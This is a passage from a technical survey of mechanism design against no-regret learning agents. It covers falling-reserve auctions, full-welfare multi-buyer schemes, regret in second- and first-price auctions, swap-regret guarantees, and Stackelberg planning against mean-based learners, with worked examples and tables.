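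The last step fails for a buyer that overbids, because it may win more often than it would by bidding its value. It also fails without monotonicity. Braverman and colleagues construct non-monotone rules that let the seller collect all but a fraction ε of welfare from a mean-based buyer that never overbids. These rules use on the order of m²/ε options for m possible values. Each low bid wins for only part of the horizon, sometimes while higher bids lose, so no single low bid is a good fixed alternative at any point. Most auctions in use are monotone, so the monotone bound is the relevant one.

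### Reading the reserve path off the solution

To reach the bound, the seller offers one bid for each value. The bid vᵢ loses for the first (1 − xᵢ) · T rounds and wins for the remaining xᵢ · T, at a price just under vᵢ. In the optimal solution, xᵢ never falls as the value rises. If it did, the seller could increase revenue without breaking any constraint by raising the smaller probability to match the larger one at a lower value. Higher bids therefore start winning earlier, and the lowest winning bid falls over time. The result is a first-price (pay-your-bid) auction with a falling reserve.

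In the example, x₂ = x₃ = 1 means that bids of 1/2 and 1 win from the start, and x₁ = 2/3 means that the reserve drops to 1/4 at T/3. The seller could leave the bid of 1 off the menu because nobody needs it.

A mean-based buyer responds as the program assumes. At value vᵢ, the total surplus from always bidding vⱼ stays at zero until that bid starts to win, then rises by vᵢ − vⱼ per round. Lower bids start winning later, but their totals rise faster. The buyer chooses the bid with the highest total so far and switches only when another bid's total catches up, so its actual surplus tracks the highest total. It ends with the largest of the amounts (vᵢ − vⱼ) · xⱼ · T, which is the surplus that the constraints require the seller to leave it.

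The seller needs to know the distribution of values to solve the program. Deng and colleagues give a falling path of reserve prices that requires only the range of values and still secures a share of welfare of the same order in the worst case. Cai and colleagues show that the program does not extend to several buyers.

### How much a falling reserve can gain

Under the equal-revenue distribution, every price from 1 to H earns exactly 1, while welfare grows like ln H. Braverman and colleagues prove that the best revenue from the learning buyer is of order log log H, so when H is large, a falling reserve can earn far more than any fixed price but far less than the full welfare. No other distribution on this range with a Myerson revenue of 1 gives the seller more.

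The proof of the lower limit uses a plan in which a bid of v wins for a fraction ln v / ln H of the horizon, at the end. The reserve at round t is then H^(1 − t/T), which falls from H to 1 by the same percentage every round. If H is one million, the reserve halves about every T/20 rounds.

For the upper limit, they compare each value v with just one lower bid, v / (1 + ln v). The surplus that the buyer must keep then cancels everything the seller gains by serving values below H / (1 + ln H). What is left is at most ln(1 + ln H), plus at most 1 from the chance that the value is exactly H. Working out both formulas for three sizes of H gives the following revenue per round as T grows:

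| H | Best fixed price | Reserve falling by a constant percentage | Upper limit on any falling reserve | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.83 | 2.72 | 5.61 |
| 1 million | 1 | 2.65 | 3.70 | 14.82 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 3.28 | 4.35 | 28.63 |

As the range of possible values widens, the ratio of the seller's revenue to that of the best fixed price grows without bound, but so slowly that the range would have to be extremely wide for the seller to earn ten times as much. The gap between revenue and welfare grows much faster. Refusing to overbid therefore protects most of the buyer's surplus when values are widely spread, although the seller still earns more than the one-shot benchmark.

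### How fine the bid grid should be

Display advertising has moved from second-price to first-price auctions, so a falling reserve is closer to practice than a menu of options that all carry a bid of 1. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, model bids as multiples of a fixed step, such as a cent. In their example, the only positive bids are 1/8 and 1/4. Values follow an equal-revenue distribution from 1/8 to 1, slightly smoothed at the top, so the Myerson revenue is 1/8. The seller sets a reserve of 1/4 for the first half of the rounds and 1/8 for the second.

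A mean-based buyer has a value of 1/2 or more about a quarter of the time, and at those values it never lowers its bid from 1/4. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the seller earns at least T/64 more than the Myerson benchmark, a gain of 12.5%. Their count leaves out some overpayment at values between 1/4 and 1/2. Including it, and ignoring the smoothing, brings the gain to about 20%. The gain rises to about 37% if the buyer can also bid 1/2 and the reserve falls from 1/2 to 1/4 at T/3 and to 1/8 at 2T/3. A reserve that falls smoothly from 1 to 1/8 at a constant percentage rate gains about 44%, so three well-spaced bids achieve most of the gain from the smooth path.

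With a finer grid of values, the guarantee also needs more rounds to become useful. When two totals cross, the mean-based property does not determine the buyer's choice for up to γT/ε′ rounds before and after the crossing, where ε′ is the smallest gap between neighboring values. With exponential weights and the gap of 1/4 in the running example, that is 44% of the horizon at 10,000 rounds and about 6% at a million. With a gap of one cent, the proof guarantees nothing even at a million rounds.

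The limits are tighter for a buyer that sees only the outcomes of its own bids. Durmann and Kleber interpret γₜ as the resolution at which a learner can identify poor options and reliably avoid them. At 10,000 rounds, their limit of order 1/√t is around 0.01, so a grid in cents is already close to the finest that any such learner could resolve. The setting of γ that Braverman and colleagues use for EXP3 is meaningful only once it drops below 1, which takes some 600 million rounds. Deng and colleagues add that when the number of options approaches the number of rounds, the buyer may not have time to try them all.

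The discount that breaks ties raises the same difficulty. Suppose the seller in the running example prices the lowest bid one cent below 1/4, and the buyer uses exponential weights with a separate copy for each value. After round T/3, a buyer with value 1/4 gains one cent from each purchase. It takes only about 53% of its chances to buy if the horizon is 10,000 rounds, 77% if it is a million and 97% if it is 100 million. With a larger discount, the buyer learns faster but the seller gives up more on every sale. A fixed price set just under a value has the same problem. The figure of 7/24 therefore applies to very long campaigns, and a seller with 10,000 rounds should expect noticeably less.

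### When the buyer is not mean-based

Some no-regret buyers adjust quickly when the reserve falls. Kumar and colleagues study online gradient ascent, which after each auction moves the buyer's bidding rule a small step in the direction that would have raised the buyer's payoff in that auction. In their two-bid example, such a buyer follows the reserve down within about √T rounds, and the seller earns only the Myerson revenue overall.

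Soon after the first cut in the reserve price, a seller can tell whether a buyer is mean-based or adapts quickly. In the running example, revenue before T/3 is 1/4 per round with either buyer. After T/3, a mean-based buyer still bids 1/2 whenever its value is 1, and revenue rises to 5/16. A buyer that adapts quickly stops bidding 1/2, and revenue stays at 1/4. Persistent high bids are weaker evidence of a particular algorithm, because an advertiser that has not updated its bids would look the same.

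The seller loses nothing by trying the cut, because 1/2 and 1/4 are both optimal fixed prices, but this is special to the example. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best fixed price is 1/2, which earns 1/4 per round. A reserve of 3/4 for half the rounds and 1/2 for the rest would earn only 7/32 per round on average from a buyer that adapts at once, an eighth less.

Buyers can also look for the overpayment. Kumar and colleagues note that many platforms tell advertisers after each auction the minimum bid that would have won. An advertiser could compare this figure with its own bids and find the 1,667 rounds in which it paid double, but a mean-based algorithm given the same figure adds it to its running totals and keeps bidding 1/2.

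## Selling to several learning buyers

Now suppose two or more buyers compete for each item, and each draws a fresh value from D every round. Any buyer can bid zero, so the seller's revenue per round cannot exceed the average of the highest value. For two buyers with the values of the running example, this limit is 21/32, or about 0.656. The Myerson revenue is 7/16, or about 0.438, which the seller can earn by posting a price of 1 to both.

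Cai and colleagues prove that the seller can get as close to the ceiling as it likes if all the buyers are mean-based. With a single buyer, the seller gives that buyer the item in every round, so it doesn't need to learn anything from the bid. With several buyers, the seller has to give the item to whoever values it most, which it can judge only from the bids. The menu must therefore lead buyers with different values to choose different options. What a buyer earns from an option also depends on the bids of the other buyers, who are learning at the same time.

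### An auction that collects the full welfare

The seller divides the horizon into P phases of 2R rounds and offers P options besides the zero bid. A dormant option wins nothing and costs nothing. An active option stands for one of the m possible values, and a buyer who chooses it enters that value as a bid in an internal auction. A retired option outbids every active one, and a buyer who wins with it pays twice the highest possible value. After each phase, every dormant option moves to the lowest value, every active option moves to the next value, and any option already at the highest value retires. All the options carry labels above twice the highest value, so buyers must be willing to bid far above their values.

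In the first R rounds of a phase, the auction behind the scenes is an ordinary second-price auction. In the last R rounds, the winner also pays a surcharge of twice the gap between the top two bids. If those bids are 0.8 and 0.5, the winner pays 0.5 in the first half and 0.5 + 2 · 0.3 = 1.1 in the second, which averages 0.8. For any top bids w_j and w_ℓ the average is

½ · [w_ℓ + (2w_j − w_ℓ)] = w_j,

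so winners pay their own bid on average, whatever their rivals bid.

Over a whole phase, an option that stands for w_k changes the running total at value v by

2R · (v − w_k) · X(w_k),

where X(w_k) is the chance that a bid of w_k wins a second-price auction against truthful rivals. The option gains while it stands for values below v, breaks even when it stands for v itself, and loses from then on. In the two-buyer example, X is 1/4, 5/8 and 7/8 for the three values. With R = 1,600, a buyer with value 1/2 has these totals in a typical phase:

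| Option now stands for | Total at the start | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 1/2 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 300 | −1,200 |

The buyer starts the phase tied between the option it has been using, which now stands for a bid of 1, and the option below it, which now stands for a bid of 1/2. The second-price rounds break the tie in favor of the lower option, because a bid of 1 sometimes wins at a price of 1. In the second half, the surcharge reduces the total for the 1/2 option, while the total for the 1/4 option keeps rising. A bid of 1/4 incurs no surcharge because it wins only when the rival also bids 1/4, which leaves no gap. The two totals are equal when the phase ends. In the next phase the lower option stands for 1/2, and the buyer moves down to it. This happens at every value, so every buyer moves down one option per phase and gains nothing over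 the whole phase.

This calculation assumes that the other buyers make the intended choices. Cai and colleagues show that if the others do so in all but a negligible share of rounds, a mean-based buyer will too. They repeat this argument for each phase in turn, starting with the highest value. Buyers with a value of 1 leave their old option quickly, because it has retired and now costs 2. Once they are bidding 1 through the new option, a buyer with a value of 1/2 who still bids 1 begins to lose money, so that buyer leaves its old option too.

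The first m − 1 phases are for setup. In phase 1 only one option is active, standing for the lowest value, and every buyer uses it. In phase 2 that option stands for the second-lowest value and a new one stands for the lowest, so only buyers with the lowest value move. By phase m each value has its own option. Until then, buyers with different values share the top option, and the seller cannot tell which of them should get the item. The seller also has to hold back some items so that the shared option wins exactly as often as it would against truthful bidders. In phase 1 of the example, the seller holds back half of the items.

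The setup phases are the only ones in which items go to waste or buyers keep a surplus. They make up (m − 1)/P of the horizon, so the seller loses a share of at most about m/P. With three values, 30 phases keep the loss below 10%. The seller needs the probabilities of the values during setup, but afterwards needs only the list of possible values.

The theorem holds for a fixed number of phases as T grows, but it needs a very large T. The proof allows the share of stray bids to grow by a constant factor in every phase. Over 30 phases, even a factor of 2 would multiply the initial error by more than 500 million, and with exponential weights the bound would become useful only after more than 10²² rounds. Real learners may stray much less than the proof allows. They may also use a different kind of algorithm, such as a strategically robust one. Zhao calls a no-regret algorithm strategically robust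 if, when all n bidders use it, the seller can earn no more than the Myerson revenue per round, up to a vanishing amount.

### Several buyers that never overbid

Buyers that rule out bids above their values would never choose these options. For a single buyer of this kind, a linear program gives the seller's best revenue and a falling reserve price achieves it. Cai and colleagues found that neither result extends to several buyers.

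The program needs a new constraint, because n buyers cannot all win the same item. Border's theorem, a standard result in auction theory, supplies it. If xⱼ is the probability that a buyer with value wⱼ wins, and x never falls as the value rises, then some auction of one item produces these probabilities exactly when, for every j,

n · Σ_{ℓ≥j} q_ℓ x_ℓ ≤ 1 − (1 − Σ_{ℓ≥j} q_ℓ)ⁿ.

The left side is the expected number of items that go to buyers with a value of wⱼ or more. The right side is the chance that at least one such buyer is present.

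The simpler extension adds only this constraint to the single-buyer program. The fuller one also tracks yⱼ, the average probability that a bid of exactly wⱼ would win, and requires that yⱼ ≥ xⱼ and that uᵢ ≥ (wᵢ − wⱼ) · yⱼ for every lower value wⱼ. Every plan satisfies both sets of constraints in the limit. The bounds on uᵢ and yⱼ follow from the same argument as with one buyer, and Border's condition applies to x because picking one round at random turns the schedule into a single auction. The condition does not apply to y, since a seller can guarantee that a bid would win even if nobody makes it.

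However, meeting the constraints does not guarantee that a suitable schedule exists. Cai and colleagues give a family of counterexamples with two buyers. In one, the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1 have probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the item always goes to the buyer with the higher value, with a coin toss for ties. The winning probabilities are then 0.25, 0.55, 0.65 and 0.85. At a value of 0.5, the constraints require a surplus of at least 0.4 · 0.25 = 0.1, which a fixed bid of 0.1 would earn. At a value of 1, they require at least 0.6 · 0.55 = 0.33, which a fixed bid of 0.4 would earn. Leaving the buyers exactly these amounts would satisfy every constraint, but no schedule can do it.

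A buyer with value 0.5 must end on the bid with the highest total payoff, which averages 0.1 per round.

- If that bid is 0.4 or more, it has won at least 55% of the time. A buyer with value 1 could have earned 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.55 = 0.375 with it, which is more than 0.33.
- If the bid is at least 0.1 but below 0.4, it must be winning 65% of the time at the end, and so must the higher bid of 0.4. This lifts the average for a bid of 0.4 above 55%, so a buyer with value 1 could again have earned more than 0.33.
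- If the bid is below 0.1, a buyer with value 0.1 could have made a profit with it, and the plan leaves that buyer nothing.

The conflict cannot arise with one buyer, because the seller can build any solution from rounds in which every bid at or above some reserve price wins.

The natural multi-buyer version of a falling reserve gives the item to a random buyer among those who bid at least the reserve, and the winner pays its bid. A linear program finds the best auction of this kind, but a different format can earn more. With two buyers and the values 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 equally likely, the best falling reserve is a constant 3/4, which earns 36/64 per round. A second-price auction with the same reserve earns 37/64, because the price rises to 1 when both buyers have a value of 1. The Myerson revenue is 38/64. The best falling reserve earns less than the best one-shot auction here because the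 random draw gives bidders no reason to outbid each other. With a single buyer, it always earns at least as much.

A cleverer linear program would not fully solve the problem either. Linear programs work on convex sets, in which any mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable, and Cai and colleagues show that the set of achievable outcomes is not convex. Their example has two buyers and the equally likely values 1, 3, 4, 7 and 30 (on a scale that ignores the model's limit of 1). In outcomes A and B alike, a buyer wins with probability 0.9 at a value of 30, 0.7 at a value of 7, and 0.3 otherwise. The outcomes differ in how often each bid wins:

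| Bid | Outcome A | Outcome B | Halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In A, a buyer bids 4 at a value of 30 and 3 at a value of 7. In B, it bids 7 at a value of 30 and 4 at a value of 7. Halfway between A and B, a bid of 4 has the highest total payoff at both values. At a value of 30, it earns 26 · 0.8 = 20.8, while a bid of 7 earns 23 · 0.9 = 20.7. Towards the end, buyers with either value therefore bid 4, and the seller cannot tell them apart. A bid used at both values can win with probability at most 0.8, but the halfway outcome requires a buyer with a value of 30 to win with probability 0.9 in every round. Alternating between A and B does not help, because buyers respond to their total payoffs across both.

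The proof assumes that the possible bids are the same as the possible values. It also concerns outcomes that specify y, so it leaves open whether the winning probabilities and surpluses alone, which determine revenue, form a convex set. Cai and colleagues suggest studying next whether a simple auction, such as the falling reserve, can come close to the best revenue.

### Second-price auctions among learners

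A seller who wants one fixed rule that brings in the usual revenue from learning bidders may not get it from a second-price auction, even though a truthful bid is best there whatever the others do. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) simulated repeated second-price auctions between two bidders who both used multiplicative weights. The bidders' values stayed at 1 and 0.5 in every round, as when an advertiser enters a value per click into bidding software and leaves it there. After a short opening period, the bidder with the higher value always won, as theory predicts, but it paid about 0.27 on average instead of the 0.5 it would have paid under truthful bidding.

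The higher bidder soon learns to bid above 0.5. After that, every bid the lower bidder is willing to make loses and earns zero, so its totals stop changing. It goes on choosing bids almost at random between 0 and 0.5, slightly favouring higher ones because of its early wins. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that this happens for any two different values. The seller loses nearly half of its revenue because the lower bidder relies on old totals, which is also why a buyer overpays under a changing schedule.

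The low price gives advertisers a reason to enter false values in their own bidding software. An advertiser with a value of 0.4 who faces a rival with 0.5 will almost never win if it enters its true value. If it enters 1, it nearly always wins and pays about 0.27, for a profit of 0.13 per round. Bidders who can pay each other can reduce the seller's revenue even further. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* describes a second-price auction in which the top bidder wins every time while the others bid zero in return for a small payment, so the seller earns nothing.

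Learners do come to bid truthfully in second-price auctions if they draw new values every round, as *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (2020) proves. A bidder with a value of 0.5 then sometimes meets a rival who bids 0.4, and learns that bidding above 0.4 earns more than bidding below it. The full-welfare auction can rely on its second-price rounds for the same reason.

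### First-price auctions among learners

When values are fixed, first-price auctions are less vulnerable to misreporting. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if two mean-based no-regret bidders settle into a stable pattern, the higher-value bidder wins and pays about the other's value. An advertiser then gains almost nothing by misreporting its value to its bidding software. The result does not extend to auctions of several advertising slots. In their two-slot first-price example with equal values, the seller gets 31% of the welfare when both advertisers report truthfully and 11% when both report strategically.

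The no-regret property is also not enough without the mean-based one. Suppose two bidders, each with a value of 1, always bid the same amount as each other and spend a quarter of the rounds at each of 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73. The average price is only 0.46, and each bidder earns about 0.271 per round. The best fixed bid, a cent above 0.46, would earn 0.265, so neither bidder has any regret.

A stronger guarantee rules such patterns out. Swap regret measures what a bidder could have gained in hindsight by replacing every use of one bid with another, bid by bid. In the example, each bidder would have gained by replacing its bids of 0 with 0.01, which would have won all of those rounds instead of half. Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026), in *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, consider bidders with low swap regret whose bids are multiples of 1/k. If v₂ is the second-highest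 value and no bidder could gain more than ε per round by swapping, average revenue is at least

v₂ − 3/k − O(εk²).

They were the first to show that the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with k. Bidders using the best general algorithm need on the order of k⁵/ε² rounds to reduce the last term to order ε. For bids in cents and ε = 0.05, this is about four trillion rounds, ignoring constant factors. If all n bidders use certain algorithms, the order falls to k²n/ε, or about 400,000 rounds for two bidders. Revenue also converged faster in their experiments than the general bound suggests.

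### Randomized truthful auctions

A seller who wants to keep a truthful format can make sure that the losing bidder continues to learn. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) studies bidders that have fixed values, use exponential weights and never overbid. It shows that in any truthful auction without randomness in which the winner makes a profit, the runner-up ends up bidding below its value on average if it learns no faster than the winner. In many such auctions, including the second-price auction, the runner-up's bids do reach its true value if it learns so much faster that the ratio of its learning rate to the winner's grows without limit as T grows. But a seller can't count on the bidder with the higher value being the slower learner.

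The remedy is an auction in which a truthful bid is strictly better than any other, whatever the rivals bid. One example, the staircase auction, picks one of two bidders by a coin toss and gives it the item with a probability equal to its bid b. If the expected payment is b²/4, a bidder with value v expects

v · b/2 − b²/4,

which is highest at b = v. Any other bid costs it (v − b)²/4 per round. A bidder with a value of 0.5 who bids 0.3 loses 0.01 every round, even if its rival always bids 1. The lead of the truthful bid therefore keeps growing, and every mean-based no-regret learner eventually adopts it.

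The staircase auction often gives the item to the wrong bidder or to nobody, but the seller only has to use it occasionally. Aggarwal and colleagues mix a small share of such rounds into an ordinary truthful auction, and the mixture is still strictly truthful. When both bidders draw their values from the same well-behaved distribution, its revenue approaches the Myerson benchmark as T grows. When values are spread evenly over the grid, a second-price auction with nearly any reserve price earns a constant amount less than it would from rational bidders. If the bidders were rational, randomization could not improve on the best reserve price.

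With a finite horizon of T rounds, the seller has to choose the share s of rounds to randomize. If the bidders use the standard learning rate, the lower bidder needs on the order of √T/s rounds to learn, and revenue is too low until then. After that, the randomized rounds cost the seller a further amount of order sT. The two losses balance when s is about T^(−1/4), and the total loss compared with truthful second-price bidding is then of order T^(3/4). Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no truthful auction with rules that stay fixed throughout can do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

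Changing the rules once reduces the loss to order √T. The seller runs the staircase auction until the bidders have learned to bid truthfully, then uses a second-price auction for the remaining rounds. The seller sets the time of the switch in advance, so bidders cannot influence it. No schedule of truthful auctions can improve on order √T, even if the seller knows both values. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the loss falls from about 32,000 to 1,000.

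These figures assume a fixed bid grid. With Δ steps between 0 and 1, the bound for the staircase schedule is of order Δ²√T, because a one-step mistake costs a bidder very little and takes a long time to show up in its totals. For bids in cents, the bound exceeds the items' total value at a million rounds and is still about 10% of that value at 10 billion. With n bidders, each is picked less often and learns more slowly, so the bound grows in proportion to n.

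## Planning against a learner in any two-player game

The auctions so far rely on features of a sale, such as the seller's ability to set prices to zero for a while. Deng and colleagues showed that an optimiser can profit from a learner without such features. In their model, a table lists what each player earns for every pair of actions, and the players repeat the game for T rounds. The learner has N actions and no private information, and all payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The benchmark is again the Stackelberg value V, which the optimiser gets when it plays its best fixed strategy α and the learner plays its best response b, breaking ties in the optimiser's favor.

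### Securing the Stackelberg value

A no-regret learner has no reason to break ties that way, so the optimiser has to make b strictly best. It can always do this if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, that is, always matched or beaten by a mixture of the others. There is then some strategy α′ against which b beats every other action by at least a fixed amount κ > 0. (This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result on linear inequalities.) The optimiser tilts its commitment slightly towards α′ and plays

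α* = (1 − δ)α + δα′

in every round, for some small δ. Against α, no reply does better than b, and against α′, every other reply does worse by at least κ. Each reply other than b therefore costs the learner at least δκ. Because its total regret is o(T), the learner departs from b in at most o(T)/(δκ) rounds, and the optimiser earns at least

VT − δ · (V − u(α′, b)) · T − o(T).

The tilt lowers the optimiser's payoff by at most 2δ per round, so for any ε > 0 the optimiser can secure at least (V − ε)T − o(T) by choosing δ small enough.

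The guarantee needs a long horizon. If δ = 0.01 and κ = 1/2, a wrong reply lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.005. With the regret bound for exponential weights with three actions, the proof allows wrong replies in up to 84% of rounds over a million rounds, and in up to 8% over 100 million.

The assumption on dominated actions matters because the optimiser may care about a choice that makes no difference to the learner. Suppose two of the learner's actions always give it the same payoff, but only one is good for the optimiser. No tilt in the optimiser's strategy can make the learner prefer that one, and a no-regret learner may choose the other forever.

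### When the optimiser can earn no more

In a constant-sum game, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same number, a learner with o(T) ordinary regret already limits the optimiser to V per round, up to o(T) in total. Let ᾱ be the optimiser's average strategy over the T rounds. The learner earns at least as much as the best fixed reply to ᾱ would have earned, minus o(T). Since the payoffs have a constant sum, the optimiser earns at most o(T) more than if the learner had played that reply throughout, which would have given the optimiser at most V per round.

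Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, add that the optimiser hardly needs to plan in such a game. If it always plays its best response to the learner's current probabilities, it earns at least V per round. No plan can earn more than VT plus the learner's regret, so this rule comes within that regret of the best plan.

In other games, the learner needs a stronger guarantee to hold the optimiser to V, and low swap regret provides it. To prove this, sort the rounds by the learner's action. For each action b, let n_b be the share of rounds in which the learner plays it, and let α^b be the optimiser's average strategy in those rounds. Let r_b be the amount per round that the learner would have gained there by switching from b to the best alternative. Then

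swap regret / T = Σ_b n_b · r_b,

optimiser's average payoff = Σ_b n_b · u(α^b, b).

If r_b = 0, then b is a best response to α^b, and u(α^b, b) is at most V by the definition of V. If r_b is positive, the optimiser may earn more. Hartline defines the "optimistic Stackelberg value" as the most the optimiser can earn from any strategy to which b is within r of a best response. This is the solution of a linear program in which r only loosens the constraints, so it exceeds V by at most L · r, where L is a constant that depends on the game. Adding up over the learner's actions gives

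optimiser's average payoff ≤ V + L · (swap regret / T),

which approaches V if swap regret is o(T). The original proof by Deng and colleagues instead counts the rounds in which b is not a best response to α^b. It treats the learner's loss in those rounds as bounded away from zero, whereas Hartline's version also covers plans under which that loss shrinks as T grows.

Ordinary regret is too weak for this argument, because good rounds with other actions can make up for bad ones with b.

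The constant L can be large. Hartline gives a game with a Stackelberg value of zero in which the optimiser can earn r/ε per round against a learner that is within r of best-responding, for r up to some small ε. If ε = 0.01, the optimiser can still earn 0.1 per round when the learner's swap regret is 0.001 per round. Standard algorithms take on the order of a million rounds to reduce swap regret to that level.

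Any no-regret algorithm gives this protection to a learner with only two actions, A and B. Replacing every A with B means playing B throughout, so ordinary regret already limits the gain. The same holds for replacing every B with A, and the gain from doing both at once is the sum of the two gains. This argument doesn't cover the two-phase auction, which earns more than the Myerson revenue with just two bids, because the buyer there has private information. With three possible values, the buyer chooses among eight rules for bidding rather than two actions.

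### Why low swap regret is also necessary

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proves a converse. If an algorithm has swap regret R on some sequence of payoffs, there is a game in which an optimiser earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg value over T rounds.

The proof turns the bad sequence into a game. Let rᵗ(j) be what the learner's action j pays in round t of that sequence, and let π be the replacement rule that would have gained the learner R. Give the optimiser one action for each round of the sequence. If the optimiser plays action i and the learner plays j, the learner earns rⁱ(j) and the optimiser earns

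½ · [rⁱ(π(j)) − rⁱ(j)].

The optimiser's payoff is thus half of what the learner would have gained by following π. If the optimiser plays action 1 in round 1, action 2 in round 2 and so on, the learner faces the bad sequence and responds as it did before, so the optimiser gets R/2 in total. If the optimiser plays a fixed strategy and the learner plays a best response j, the optimiser gets zero or less, because switching to π(j) cannot help the learner.

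This game gives the optimiser one action per round, but 2^N actions are enough. These can be all the ways of paying the learner either 1 or −1 for each of its N actions, since any payoffs in between are an average of these. The smaller game depends only on the replacement rule π, and there are finitely many such rules. So if an algorithm's swap regret keeps growing in proportion to T, there must be one fixed game in which it loses to an optimiser at infinitely many horizons.

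The result shows that no guarantee weaker than low swap regret makes a learner safe in all games. But the proof builds its game around the weakness of a particular algorithm, so a learner with high swap regret does not necessarily lose in other games, and it does not lose in constant-sum games.

A learner that adapts quickly can still let an optimiser earn more than the Stackelberg value. In first-price auctions, online gradient ascent follows a falling reserve price closely enough to hold the seller to the Myerson revenue. But *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) describes a game with three actions per player in which the same kind of learner does much worse. The learner's regret is at most of order √T on every stretch of rounds, yet an optimiser that switches actions each time the learner settles on one earns about T/2, compared with a Stackelberg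 value of T/3.

### Top for half the time, then Bottom

Deng and colleagues give a small game in which every mean-based learner loses to a simple plan. The optimiser chooses Top or Bottom, and the learner chooses Left, Mid or Right. Each cell shows the optimiser's payoff first and the learner's second, on a scale from −2 to 2:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
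| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser would like to play Bottom against Right, but Mid is the learner's best response to Bottom. If the optimiser commits to Bottom with probability above 1/2, the learner plays Mid and the optimiser gets −2. If the probability is 1/2 or less, the optimiser gets 0 when the learner plays Left and at most 0 when the learner plays Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

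Now suppose the optimiser plays Top for the first 5,000 rounds and Bottom for the next 5,000. The table shows the running total for each learner action after each half.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Left | Mid | Right | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Top | Left | 500 | −5,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −4,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Bottom | Right | −4,500 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |

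During the first half, Left earns the learner slightly more than Right, while Mid loses 1 per round. After the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left's earlier gains are gone within 500 rounds, and Right takes the lead with a total of zero. Mid is now the best reply and earns 1 per round, but its total is 5,000 below Right's at the switch and catches up only in the last round. In the auctions, the seller built up a good record for an option and then charged for it. Here the optimiser gives Mid, the only action that could hurt the optimiser, such a bad record that the learner avoids it for the rest of the game.

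The learner ends with a total of zero, the same as if it had played Mid or Right in every round, so it has no regret. Its swap regret is 4,500, because playing Mid every time it played Right would have earned it 1 more in each of the last 4,500 rounds.

In the original version of the game, Left has a payoff of √γ against Top instead of 0.1, where γ is the learner's mean-based parameter. This payoff shrinks as the horizon grows, and the optimiser earns T − o(T). With a fixed payoff of 0.1, the optimiser earns 0.9T, but the game stays the same at every horizon.

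An actual learner switches between actions more gradually. With exponential weights and a learning rate of √(ln 3 / T), it takes a while to favour Left over Right, because Left gains only 0.1 on Right per round. The optimiser loses 2 each time the learner plays Right during this early period. Near the end, the learner also starts to play Mid. Over 10,000 rounds, the optimiser earns about 7,400 instead of 9,000.

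### The plan as a path

Finding the best plan for a given game is harder than checking a plan. Deng and colleagues treat the search as a control problem, the kind engineers solve to steer machines. A mean-based learner's next action depends almost entirely on the running totals of its N actions. These totals form the state, a point in N-dimensional space that starts at the origin. The space divides into N regions, one for each action, and the learner plays action j while the state is in the region where j has the highest total.

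A plan is a list of steps (α₁, t₁), …, (α_k, t_k), in which the optimiser plays the mixed strategy αᵢ for a share tᵢ of the rounds. With totals measured as a fraction of T, step i moves the state in a straight line from Pᵢ₋₁ to

Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ · (u_L(αᵢ, b₁), …, u_L(αᵢ, b_N)),

where u_L is the learner's payoff. If a step would cross from one region into another, it is split at the border, so that the learner plays a single action jᵢ during each step. The optimiser's average payoff is then

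U(π) = Σᵢ tᵢ · u(αᵢ, jᵢ).

Let U* be the highest value that any path can reach or approach. For any ε > 0, some oblivious plan earns at least (U* − ε)T − o(T) against every mean-based learner. No oblivious plan can guarantee (U* + ε)T against all of them, because when several actions have nearly equal totals, a mean-based learner may pick the one that is worst for the optimiser.

Three observations simplify the search. Only the differences between totals affect the learner, so the state has N − 1 dimensions. The optimiser can merge consecutive steps in the same region into one step that uses their average strategy, since the learner's action does not change and the payoff depends only on how often the optimiser plays each of its actions. Doubling the length of every step doubles all the totals but leaves the learner's sequence of actions unchanged, so the problem is scale-invariant. If a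 path returns to its starting point P, or to a point λP further out in the same direction, the optimiser can therefore repeat it, on a larger scale if necessary, and earn the path's average payoff indefinitely.

In the Top-then-Bottom game, merging reduces the plan to two steps. The optimiser plays Top with probability 10/11 and Bottom with probability 1/11 for the first 55% of the rounds, then plays Bottom to the end. The payoff formula gives 0.55 · 0 + 0.45 · 2 = 0.9, as before. The totals for Left and Right now stay tied at zero throughout the first step, so this step runs along the border between them. The formula lets the optimiser choose the learner's action on a border, but a learner that chose Right there would lower the optimiser's payoff by about 1.64 per round. In practice, the optimiser should therefore play Top a little more often at the start.

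Deng and colleagues conjecture that the best payoff comes either from a path that starts at the origin and takes at most N steps, each in a different region, or from a repeatable path from some P to λP with the same limit on its steps. If so, the search would be much more manageable, because finding the best path from the origin is a linear program once the order of the regions is fixed, and with three learner actions there are only 15 possible orders.

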